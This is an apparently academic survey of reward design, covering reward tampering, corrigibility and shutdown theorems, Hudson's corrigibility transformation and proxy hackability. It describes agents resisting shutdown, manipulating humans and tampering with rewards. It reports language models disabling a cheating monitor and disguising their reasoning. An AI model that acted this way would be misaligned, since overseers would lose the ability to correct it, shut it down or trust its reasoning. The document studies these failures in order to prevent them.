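Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that the second kind of agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function, assuming that the function affects the world only through the agent's own actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption could fail if others can read the function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. This kind of agent also has no reason to protect its function from accidental damage.

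Another approach is to have the agent learn the intended reward function through a process that its actions cannot bias. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent cannot manipulate a learning process that is "uninfluenceable" in this sense. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two versions. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the *counterfactual* version, the agent works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function.

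In both versions, the agent may still have an incentive to seek more information and might get it by bad means, such as interrogating the user against their will. Direct learning also depends on assumptions about how feedback relates to the user's wishes. The agent cannot check these assumptions against data, because it never observes the intended reward.

If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a designer can prevent tampering with the reward function's input by defining rewards on histories and rewarding the action that policy would take. This does not prevent tampering with the function itself, because once a new function replaces the original, the original can no longer penalize the agent.

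| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present reward function, later changes taken into account | The agent | Also protects a bad reward function |
| Present reward function, later changes ignored | The agent | Gives no reason to protect a good function from accidents |
| Direct learning | The agent | Relies on untestable assumptions about feedback |
| Counterfactual reward function | The agent | May ignore a correction that the safe policy would not have prompted |
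| Rewards on histories | The class | Does not protect the reward function itself |
| Rewards on the agent's beliefs | The class and the agent | The designer has to know what the beliefs mean |

The first four remedies make the designer's choice of rule matter again, but they do not supply a good rule. Marklund and colleagues' argument for catastrophe still applies, because it concerns an agent that would gain nothing by seizing a signal. However, they assume that the designer's knowledge of the environment does not influence the reward function, which rules out penalties tailored to particular tricks. A designer who knows which tricks the agent could use may do better than their result suggests.

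### Rewards on the agent's model of the world

The last remedy in the table, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to calculate the reward from the agent's model of the world. An agent that plans ahead usually keeps such a model and updates it with each observation. If a robot tapes a photograph over its lens, its model includes the taped photograph and still contains an open box, so the robot gets no reward for the photograph.

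Everitt, Hutter and colleagues test the idea on another version of their grid, in which the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its own lens. If it adds too many, all the pictures fall off. Because the agent may then see the real diamonds again, keeping track of them helps a model trained to predict future images. If the pictures could never come off, the real diamonds might not affect any future image, and keeping track of them would then not improve the model's predictions.

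Defining rewards on the agent's beliefs allows more reward functions than defining them on the current image, but no more than defining them on whole histories, because the agent works out its beliefs from its history. The agent must also be changed to judge actions by the effects on the world that its present model predicts. Otherwise it could improve its score by corrupting the model.

On his page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair answer about accuracy, but even with a perfectly accurate model, the designer still has to work out which part of it to reward.

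Suppose the designer wants the agent to produce diamonds. The agent's model may consist of millions of numbers, none of them labelled "diamond". The designer can show the agent many scenes, record which ones contain a diamond, and train a second program to recognise these scenes from the numbers in the model. But if the camera worked properly in every scene, "there is a diamond" and "the camera shows a diamond" fit the records equally well. This is the same ambiguity as in the magic box, but now the designer's program has to resolve it. Adding scenes with fake diamonds would help, but only against the kinds of fake the designer has thought of.

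A slightly wrong concept might still be good enough. If the program recognised only cut diamonds, the agent would neglect rough ones but still produce a great many diamonds. But an optimal policy produces whatever the program rates most highly, which may be something no person would call a diamond. Tiny changes to a picture can similarly make an image classifier mistake one object for another. However, researchers have made some classifiers much more robust, and they have found parts of trained networks that track human concepts such as the sentiment of a text. These findings make it plausible that a designer could locate the concept of a diamond in a trained network well enough for ordinary use, but they do not show that the concept would withstand an agent searching for its errors.

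Even after locating the concept, the designer has to check how it is represented again whenever the model changes. In an example from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second.

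## Rewards meant to let humans correct the agent

A designer who can't foresee every fault in a reward function may hope to fix them later, which is possible only if the agent allows it. An agent that lets people correct it, redirect it or shut it down is called *corrigible*. The designer could therefore count a policy as good if it leaves people free to correct the agent, and ask whether any reward function makes only such policies optimal.

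Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper. As Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their conditions, a corrigible agent

- shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button;
- does not stop people from pressing the button;
- does not press it or get others to press it;
- builds only agents that also respect shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

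A reward for staying on encourages the agent to block the shutdown button, while a reward for shutting down encourages it to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues found it difficult to define a utility function that avoids both problems.

### Letters and colours

In 2021, Turner examined the problem in a very small environment in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, which he posted under the name TurnTrout. He later renamed the post *A Certain Formalization of Corrigibility Is VNM-Incoherent*.

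The environment has three places, A, B and C. The agent starts in B, acts for ten steps and receives a single reward at the end, which depends on where it finishes. After the agent's first action, a human corrects it by imposing a new policy that leads to A, unless that action was "disable". If the agent chooses "disable", it can then move freely between the three places. Turner colours the states after a correction blue and the states after "disable" red, so the agent can finish in blue A, red A, red B or red C.

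An agent is *weakly corrigible* to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies does not choose "disable", and *strictly corrigible* if none of its optimal policies chooses "disable". The existence claim requires strict corrigibility.

If the reward can depend on colour, a good reward function is easy to find. A reward of 1 in blue A and 0 elsewhere makes accepting the correction the only optimal choice. Turner shows that such functions are a minority. Four numbers can be distributed among the four possible final states in 24 ways, and accepting the correction is strictly best only if blue A has the highest number. This happens in six of the 24 ways if one number is higher than the rest, and in none if two tie for highest. At most one quarter of the redistributions therefore lead to strict corrigibility, and with n places the bound is 1/(n + 1). Like the theorem about power-seeking,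 this bound allows exceptions.

If the reward depends only on the letter, blue A and red A give the same reward. The agent can disable the correction and still walk to A, so disabling is always at least as good as accepting. No reward on letters therefore makes the agent strictly corrigible, and the existence claim is false for this class. Even weak corrigibility requires A to have the highest reward already. As Turner notes, the human can then only send the agent where it was already willing to go.

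### Corrections that nobody has chosen yet

Designers want corrigible agents because they do not know in advance which correction they will need. Turner therefore looks for a single reward function that works whether the human would send the agent to A, B or C.

Suppose again that the reward depends only on the letter. Weak corrigibility to A requires R(A) to be at least as high as R(B) and R(C), and the same holds for B and C. All three requirements are met only if R(A) = R(B) = R(C). So only a constant reward makes the agent weakly corrigible to all three corrections, and it also makes every policy that chooses "disable" optimal.

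A reward of 1 in every blue state and 0 in every red one does better, because it makes the agent strictly corrigible to all three corrections. But Turner then changes the environment so that the human does not plan to correct the agent but can be manipulated into doing so. An agent that receives more reward in blue states than in all others will manipulate the human, while one that receives the same reward in blue states as in others has no reason to accept a correction in the original environment.

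This conflict explains the title of the post. Preferences between uncertain prospects are *VNM-coherent*, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, if they satisfy four axioms. An agent with such preferences acts as if it assigns a fixed number to each outcome and maximises the expected value of that number. Turner's corrigible agent would have to prefer corrected states in one environment and not in another, which no fixed assignment of numbers to final states allows. A reward on letters and colours can make the agent corrigible if a different reward is used for each environment.

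The conflict also depends on giving the same colour to an agent that has disabled correction and to one that people simply haven't corrected. A commenter proposed a third colour, black, for agents that people haven't corrected but still could. Suppose the agent earns 3, 5 and 2 in black A, B and C, and 1 in every red state. If the human corrects it, it receives compensation that brings its total to 5, the most it could have earned without a correction. The agent then gets 1 if it disables correction, and 5 if it is either corrected or left alone.

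The agent now has no reason to disable correction, but it also has no reason to avoid manipulating the human. Turner replied that manipulation is still weakly optimal, so the agent is not strictly corrigible. Penalizing manipulation would make it suboptimal, but the reward would then have to depend on how the agent reached its final state.

### A reward for the whole episode

Another commenter objected that Turner's proof works only if the reward depends on the final state alone. The commenter thought corrigibility concerns the methods an agent uses, not the state it ends up in, so the reward should depend on the whole trajectory, including the actions.

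The objection is right about this environment. Suppose the agent's final reward is between 0 and 1, depending on which letter it reaches, minus 2 if it chose "disable". Accepting any correction earns at least 0 and disabling earns at most −1, so the agent is strictly corrigible to A, B and C even though the reward is not constant. If the human has no plan to correct it, the agent gains nothing by provoking a correction, because it can walk to the best letter itself. A second penalty, for manipulating the human, removes any remaining tie.

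This is a special case of rewarding the right action. In the comments, Turner gives a similar reward based on the agent's history, but he calls the approach "hacky" because it only picks out the bad action and forbids it.

His impossibility proof therefore holds for rewards on final states, and he thinks it also covers rewards on the final state and final action. For rewards on whole trajectories, the difficulty is practical. Suppose the agent can also prevent a correction by telling the human that all is well, and the designer did not think of this. If C is worth 1 and A is worth 0, the agent earns 1 by reassuring the human and 0 by accepting a correction to A. Another penalty would fix this, but a capable agent may have too many ways of avoiding correction for anyone to list.

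Turner discusses one method that does not need such a list. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. If people would have shut down an idle agent, disabling the switch greatly changes what the agent can achieve, so it incurs a large penalty. In tests, the method made an agent accept shutdown in a fairly narrow set of situations, and Turner does not regard it as a solution.

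In a note added to the post in 2023, he stands by the post's narrow technical claims but calls them practically irrelevant to alignment, partly because real policies are not optimal.

### The shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) derived more general results that apply to any agent whose preferences meet six conditions. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the conditions and the first theorem. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to press it.

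Suppose the chance that the button gets pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent the press and 0.9 if the agent tries to press it. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, then leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, preventing 9.4 and pressing 4.6. If the two values are swapped, pressing is best. Thornley's first theorem generalises this. An agent that prefers what follows when nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to press it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), his theorems show that such agents often interfere even when they must give up something to do so, and that two qualities that make an agent useful, patience and the ability to discriminate between options, can strengthen the incentive to interfere.

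An agent that maximises expected reward satisfies five of the conditions, which are familiar principles of rational choice. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. This condition resembles Turner's restriction to final states, and a reward that depends on actions can violate it. In the example, a penalty of 3 for interfering lowers the value of preventing to 6.4, so leaving the button alone is best. The first theorem therefore allows a good reward function, but implies that it must either depend on the interference itself or make the agent exactly indifferent to shutdown.

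Thorstad questions whether such results show that people could not shut down an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. The agent might value human welfare and so prefer shutdown to catastrophe. Thornley's theorem implies that it would then try to press the button, but Thorstad does not count this as a failure, since encouraging shutdown may be desirable in such a case. Counting such policies as good makes it easier for some reward function to have a good optimal policy. However, the designer would still need a reward function that ranks catastrophes correctly, and a corrigible agent was wanted because the designer may have got such things wrong.

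Nayebi claims more broadly that no single reward function meets all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a class of environments in which the agent can shut itself down, tamper with its rewards and cause catastrophes. Nayebi assumes that being off earns 0 and that catastrophic states earn more than 0. A designer who could choose the rewards freely would not have to let catastrophic states earn more than 0.

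Nayebi's solution is a weighted sum of five terms: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The weights ensure that the safety terms outweigh the task. The sum is one number per step, so it is still a single reward function. It works largely because it rewards the agent for an action, waiting for approval.

For tasks with several steps, Nayebi's theorem applies only to very short-sighted agents. It requires the weight on side effects to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights, where γ is the discount factor. Because that weight is the smallest of the four, their sum is more than four times as large, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9.

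### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2026, ICML) shows how to convert almost any reward function into one that gives the agent no reason to avoid updates. An *update* is a change to the agent's goal, such as a shutdown, that people request through a designated channel. The designer does not need to list the ways the agent might block an update.

In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request before it can reach its target. A button away from the direct route disables these requests. If the agent can refuse shutdown, it goes straight to the target and refuses any shutdown request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent goes to the button first. If the designer makes the reward for shutting down large enough, the agent steps on the tile repeatedly until a request comes.

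The transformation has four steps:

1. **Free refusal.** Every action comes in two versions, one that rejects any update and one that accepts it. Because rejecting costs nothing, an agent with the original goal has no reason to pay for another way of blocking updates, such as a detour.
2. **Prediction.** For each action, the designer or a trained model estimates the total discounted reward the agent would earn under the original reward function if it took this action, rejected updates and then continued optimally.
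3. **Short-sightedness.** This estimate becomes the immediate reward for both versions of the action, and the new discount factor is 0. The agent simply chooses the action with the highest reward, while the estimate accounts for the future.
4. **Bonus.** The version that accepts updates earns a small extra amount, δ.

The new reward is therefore

reward for an action = Q(state, action, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates

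where Q is the estimate from the second step. Suppose the target is worth 32, γ is 0.95, the direct route takes ten steps, the detour adds four, and the tile triggers a request with probability 0.9. Treating each course as a single choice, with δ = 8, gives these values:

| Course | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject shutdown | 19.16 | 19.16 |
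| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.92 | 27.16 |
| Button first, reject shutdown | 15.61 | 15.61 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 15.61 | 23.61 |

With any positive δ, taking the direct route and accepting shutdown goes from the worst option to the best. The agent receives δ for choosing to accept shutdown, whether or not a request comes, so it gains nothing by triggering a request.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's optimal actions would be the same even if updates never took effect. The main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original reward function does not reward the agent for keeping a particular goal. Until the first update request, the agent also collects as much of the original reward, on average, as an agent pursuing the original goal directly. This comparison assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

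The proof is short. The new reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action, and the estimate already assumes that the agent rejects updates, so neither depends on whether an update would really take effect.

This shows that some reward function has an optimal policy that is good by Hudson's definition, once the environment is changed to include a free option to reject and the discount factor is also changed. Unlike the rule of rewarding the right action, the transformation requires only good predictions of the original reward.

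Hudson also proves a result in the opposite direction, about agents meant to let people override an action while it is under way, for instance to stop something dangerous. If such an agent has a rich enough choice of actions, it has a reason to avoid being interrupted unless its goal is short-sighted and its reward does not depend on what the action leads to. This supports the commenter who told Turner that the reward has to cover what the agent does and not just the result.

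The same feature protects against some forms of wireheading. The agent gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any tampering comes too late to affect that reward.

### Tests on grids and language models

Hudson first trained agents on a grid with two tiles that could shut them down, one of which was the designated channel. The table gives results from 64 training runs for each version, with both tiles active.

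| Version | Accepted shutdown through the designated channel | Disabled the designated channel | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% | 88% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 11% | 86% |
| No option to reject | 0% | 63% | 48% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% | 11% |

Since the tile sends a request only 90 per cent of the time, 89 per cent is close to the maximum. When neither tile was active, the transformed agent always reached the target. But the comparison partly reflects the training method. With a reward of 128 for shutting down and only 32 for reaching the target, shutting down would be optimal, but these agents rarely shut down. All the agents had first practised routes on which they rejected shutdown.

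In the second test, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted 95 to 98 per cent of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while the ordinary agent rejected about 95 per cent. An agent that could not reject updates avoided supervised fruit and picked less of the ripe fruit.

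In the third test, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, told them to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating in their reasoning. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. A prompt based on the transformation reduced this to 1 per cent, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

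That prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The fall from 73 to 1 per cent may therefore reflect little more than the models following that instruction. Most of the attempts at disguise also came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

### What the transformation leaves open

The transformation removes the incentive to block updates, but it doesn't guarantee that people can make them. If the button lay on the direct route and worked as soon as the agent stepped on it, the agent would still take that route and so disable the requests. If the designer counts a policy as good only when correction remains possible, the transformed reward function fails in this environment. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect.

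The agent may also block updates if doing so does not reduce its reward, since blocking and not blocking are then equally good for it. Hudson therefore recommends designing the update system so that disrupting it reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

The estimate assumes that the agent will reject updates, so the agent has no reason to prepare for them. A kitchen robot carrying a pan of hot oil would not put the pan down before entering an area where people often switch robots off, unless the original reward function gave it a reason to.

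A corrigible agent might also build another agent that is not corrigible. Hudson extends the transformation with a large penalty to prevent this, but the designer has to know which actions create such agents. This is a narrower version of the problem of listing every bad action.

Finally, the transformed agent pursues the original goal until someone corrects it. If the original reward favours painting a room blue over collecting blue blocks, the agent paints the room unless the designer notices in time to correct it.

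## One reward function for imperfect agents and for many environments

The existence claim is about an agent that follows an optimal policy in an environment the designer has already specified. But many agents fall slightly short of the optimum, and designers often have to choose a reward function before they know where the agent will work. A reward function whose optimal policies are all good can fail in either situation.

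### A small loss and a large disaster

Suppose a reward function gives 0 for the action the designer wants and −1 for any other, with discount factor γ = 0.99. An agent does as it should until step 100, when it takes one wrong action that burns down the hospital. After the fire, it takes the actions the designer's policy prescribes, so it receives no further penalty.

| Behaviour | Value |
|---|---|
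| Always takes the wanted action | 0 |
| Burns down the hospital at step 100, otherwise as wanted | −0.37 |
| Makes one harmless slip at the first step | −1 |
| Makes a harmless slip at one step in 50, at random | −2 |
| Deviates at every step | −100 |

The disaster lowers the return by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, out of a possible loss of 100. The reward function has the right optimal policy, but it ranks arson above a harmless slip.

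A larger penalty for the disaster gives only limited protection because, whatever the penalty, a late enough disaster reduces the agent's return by less than any fixed tolerance. With a penalty of 1,000, an agent that burns down the hospital at step 1,000 loses only about 0.04. A stricter standard for the agent would be more useful. If its expected loss is below 1 from every state it reaches, counted afresh from that state, then it is never certain to deviate, though it may still do so with some probability.

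*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* argues that the optimal policy is often impossible to find in a complex environment, so a reward function should also correctly rank the imperfect policies that a search might produce.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues study three ways in which a designer might define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse;
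- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which can express, for example, that the agent should either arrive safely at its goal in under 30 steps or at least get to an intermediate point in under 20.

They prove that for each type there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. They compare it to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

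For example, suppose the care robot now moves between rooms A and B on a fixed route, and can read a story or play music in each room. The designer wants one of the two patients to get a story and the other to get music, but does not mind who gets which. The table shows what happens at γ = 0.9 if the designer gives a reward of 1 for a story in A, 1 for music in B and 0 otherwise.

| In A | In B | Acceptable? | Value |
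|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Music | Yes | 10 |
| Story | Story | No | 5.26 |
| Music | Music | No | 4.74 |
| Music | Story | Yes | 0 |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to 10, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The two sums are equal under any reward function over rooms and actions, because each pair of policies includes every combination of room and action once. If both acceptable policies were optimal, the unacceptable ones would be too, whatever the discount factor.

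This does not make the existence claim false, because the only optimal policy in the table is acceptable. The existence claim requires every optimal policy to be good, whereas Abel and colleagues also require every good policy to be optimal. A designer who is content with one good policy can still get it with a reward function.

The extra requirement matters when the agent is imperfect. The other acceptable policy, playing music in A and reading in B, has the lowest value in the table, so a robot that learned it would seem to be doing as badly as possible. Skalse and colleagues counted the possible rankings in a similar environment, where each action leads to a particular state. Four policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but Markov rewards can produce only 12 of them.

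Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. If the only unacceptable policy were to play music in both rooms, a reward of 1 for each story would meet this standard. No reward could make the three acceptable policies equal in value and still better than the fourth. The original task fails even the weaker standard, because the two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones.

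### Finding the reward by linear programming

For a finite environment and a given list of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or proves that none exists. It first calculates the occupancies of the acceptable policies and of their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then solves a linear programme to find rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every neighbour a lower one, with the largest possible margin. If the margin is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

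The algorithm can ignore the other policies because an agent can improve any policy that is not optimal by changing its action in one state at a time. These improvements have to end at an acceptable policy, so they pass through a neighbour on the way. The neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy, and every acceptable policy beats the neighbour, so every acceptable policy also beats the starting policy. With 30 states and two actions, a single acceptable policy has 30 neighbours, out of more than a billion policies. The calculation takes much longer if only a few reward values are allowed. Abel and colleagues prove that a version with finitely many values is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

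Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their environments usually had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly all settings, it could not express some of the sets. The expressible share fell as the sets became larger and as the policies within a set became less alike. They warn, however, that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

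These results give little evidence of how often a designer would meet the problem, since people do not choose acceptable policies at random. They also do not affect the existence claim, since a designer can still pick one policy from any of these sets and reward its actions.

### When optimising a substitute is safe

A designer who cannot write down the true reward function has to use a substitute, or *proxy*. Skalse and colleagues call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

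In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward.

The first proxy also becomes hackable when policies can use chance. It gives 0.5 to a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, and 0 to a robot that always cleans the kitchen. The true reward gives them 0.5 and 1, so it ranks them in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, when all policies that use chance are included, a true reward and a proxy are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

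The proof is short if policies may also depend on history. An unhackable pair must share a best policy and a worst policy. The agent can toss a biased coin at the start and follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. Suppose some other policy is as good as a 60 per cent chance of heads under the true reward, but only as good as a 40 per cent chance under the proxy. Then tossing a fair coin is worse than this policy under the true reward but better under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy if the pair is unhackable, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

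The same theorem applies even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The exception is a finite list of policies, for which every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, ranks the policies differently and is not constant.

Unhackability is neither necessary nor sufficient for all of a reward's optimal policies to be good. The reward in the hospital example is hackable because it ranks the disaster above the slip, but its only optimal policy is the one the designer wants. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to every true reward, but every policy is optimal under it, including the worst.

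Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values, and that a policy trained on a learned reward should be checked before deployment. They accept that their definition may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference in true reward is tiny or no agent would ever find those policies. A proxy for washing dishes is hackable partly because it doesn't reward solving climate change, which an agent is unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes.

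### Two wards

A designer may also have to choose one reward function for several environments. Suppose the care robot, which can again choose to stay or go, might work in either of two wards. In the first, a nurse in room B sends it back to A after every visit. In the second, a nurse in room A sends it on to B. The robot starts in A and can find out how its ward works. The designer wants it to alternate between the rooms in both wards. The table gives values for rewards on rooms, with γ = 0.9.

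| Ward | Behaviour | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0 in A, 1 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alternate | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| First | Stay in A | 10 | 0 |
| Second | Alternate | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Second | Move to B for good | 1 | 9 |

In the first ward, alternating is the only optimal behaviour exactly when B has the higher reward. In the second, A must have the higher reward for this to hold. So every ward has a reward function that works, but no single reward function works in all of them. A proof that each ward has one does not help a designer who has to choose before knowing the ward.

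Abel and colleagues prove the same point with a pair of environments in which the two actions have opposite effects. They conclude that a designer who is uncertain about the environment may not be able to find a suitable reward function. For any finite collection of environments with the same states and actions, their algorithm can check whether one reward function suits them all by combining their requirements in one linear programme. The conflict Turner describes between accepting correction and not manipulating people also has this form.

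The proof by Abel and colleagues covers only rewards on states, though they suspect that similar cases exist for wider classes of reward. For the two wards, letting the reward depend on the action is enough. A reward of 0 for "go" and −1 for "stay" makes going at every step optimal in both. More generally, if one deterministic policy is good in every environment, rewarding its actions makes it optimal in all of them, because the argument for that rule does not use the transition probabilities.

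Rewards on results can carry over to new environments where rewards on actions cannot, because the right action may vary between environments. Suppose a green button starts the conveyor belt in one factory and tips the stock onto the floor in another, while a red button does the reverse. No fixed list of right actions suits both factories. Rewarding a running belt and penalizing stock on the floor works in both, provided the robot can learn what the buttons do.

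### Preferences that do not depend on the environment

Bowling and colleagues start from the designer's preferences between histories, or lotteries over histories, and leave the environment out. If a Markov reward matches these preferences, it ranks policies correctly in every environment with the same observations and actions. Abel and Ho note that this approach also covers partially observable environments and policies that depend on history.

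They prove that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if the designer likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then they like X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
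- *Continuity*: if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. Suppose the designer prefers one history to another by a certain amount. If the same step t comes before both, the preference must shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The value u of a history h that follows step t is then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

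where r(t) is the reward for the step. The discount may vary from step to step, which the fixed γ used elsewhere does not allow.

Both care-robot examples violate the fifth axiom, which says that a common first step may weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. In the first, the designer prefers music in B after a story in A, but prefers a story after music in A. In the second, if the designer describes histories by rooms alone, the preference for alternating also violates the axiom, since they want B after A and A after B. The designer can fix this by including more of the past. A reward of 1 whenever the current room differs from the previous one makes alternating optimal in both wards.

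Other goals conflict with independence. Suppose a designer wants a robot to pack as many parcels as possible in a single shift, with at most a 5 per cent chance of an accident. Fast work packs 10 parcels with an 8 per cent chance of an accident, and slow work packs 6 with a 2 per cent chance. The designer prefers slow work, because fast work exceeds the limit. If a coin toss decides whether the robot works at all, fast work averages 5 parcels with a 4 per cent chance of an accident, and slow work averages 3 with a 1 per cent chance. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers fast work.

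Whether a suitable reward function exists here depends on what counts as good. If every shift within the limit counts as good, a reward of 1 per parcel and −100 per accident is suitable, because it makes slow work optimal, with a value of 4 against 2 for fast work. The best result within the limit is 8 parcels, which comes from tossing a coin to choose between fast and slow work. If only that result counts as good, no reward based on parcels and accidents is suitable, because any that makes the coin toss optimal also makes fast work optimal.

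*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* identifies three families of goals whose rankings of policies Markov rewards usually cannot reproduce. One family is goals that combine several rewards. A Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. No weighted sum does when the care robot is judged by whichever patient it sees less. A reward for "go" still makes alternating optimal, but it misranks some other policies. For example, if the robot moves to B at once and stays there, the neglected patient gets 10 per cent of discounted time and the robot earns 1. If it waits one step in A before moving to B, that patient's share rises to 19 per cent, but the robot earns only 0.9.

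Another family of examples involves risk. A designer might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses another 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this unless the state records the first reward.

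The remaining family concerns what an agent *could* do, such as the instruction that it always be able to return to its starting point. A designer who knows the building can work out which rooms have no way back and penalise entering them. In another building, different doors may lock behind the agent, so the same penalties could be wrong.

### A reward chosen before the environment is known

Marklund and colleagues' bound on the information in a safe proxy also concerns many environments, because the designer must choose the proxy without using any knowledge of the environment.

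A simple case in the paper shows why using one proxy for many environments takes a lot of information. Outcomes fall at random into L groups, and the environment determines which group the agent can reach. The agent picks the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. The proxy is safe on average only if its highest-ranked outcome is safe in enough of the groups, and information about one group reveals nothing about the others. The bound on the number of bits therefore grows in proportion to L.

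The class includes the true reward, and an agent that maximised the true reward would do as well as possible in every environment. So the stronger statement, that one reward function works in every environment, is also true in this model.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result about weaker agents, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a mixture of the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. It then chooses a new mixture that maximises

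λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the starting mixture

where λ sets how hard it optimises. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better on average than the starting policies. The result requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and the starting policies must sometimes differ in true value. It does not tell the designer which λ to use or guarantee a gain of any particular size.

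Weaker optimisation helps here because the agent in Goldilocks' law stays close to the *behaviour* of policies that are safe on average. It doesn't help in the hospital because the arsonist comes close only to the optimal *value*, which a policy can do while behaving very differently from the optimal policy.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was an early response to uncertainty about the environment. It proposes that an agent treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and take into account the environment the designer had in mind.

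In one example, a designer builds a robot to reach a target quickly, on dirt paths where possible and across grass if necessary. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function does not penalise it properly. If the robot meets lava and optimises the reward function as written, it may drive straight through.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they test them:

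probability of the designed reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the designed reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent combines this model of the designer with its initial beliefs to infer which true rewards are plausible. The training environment has no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it fit the designer's choice equally well. The agent therefore stays uncertain whether the true reward penalises lava.

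Suppose crossing the lava saves 3 points, and the agent thinks a true penalty of 10 and no penalty are equally likely. The expected penalty is 5, so it takes the detour. If it had initially given the penalty a probability of only 0.1, the expected penalty would be 1 and it would cross. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the method with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities.

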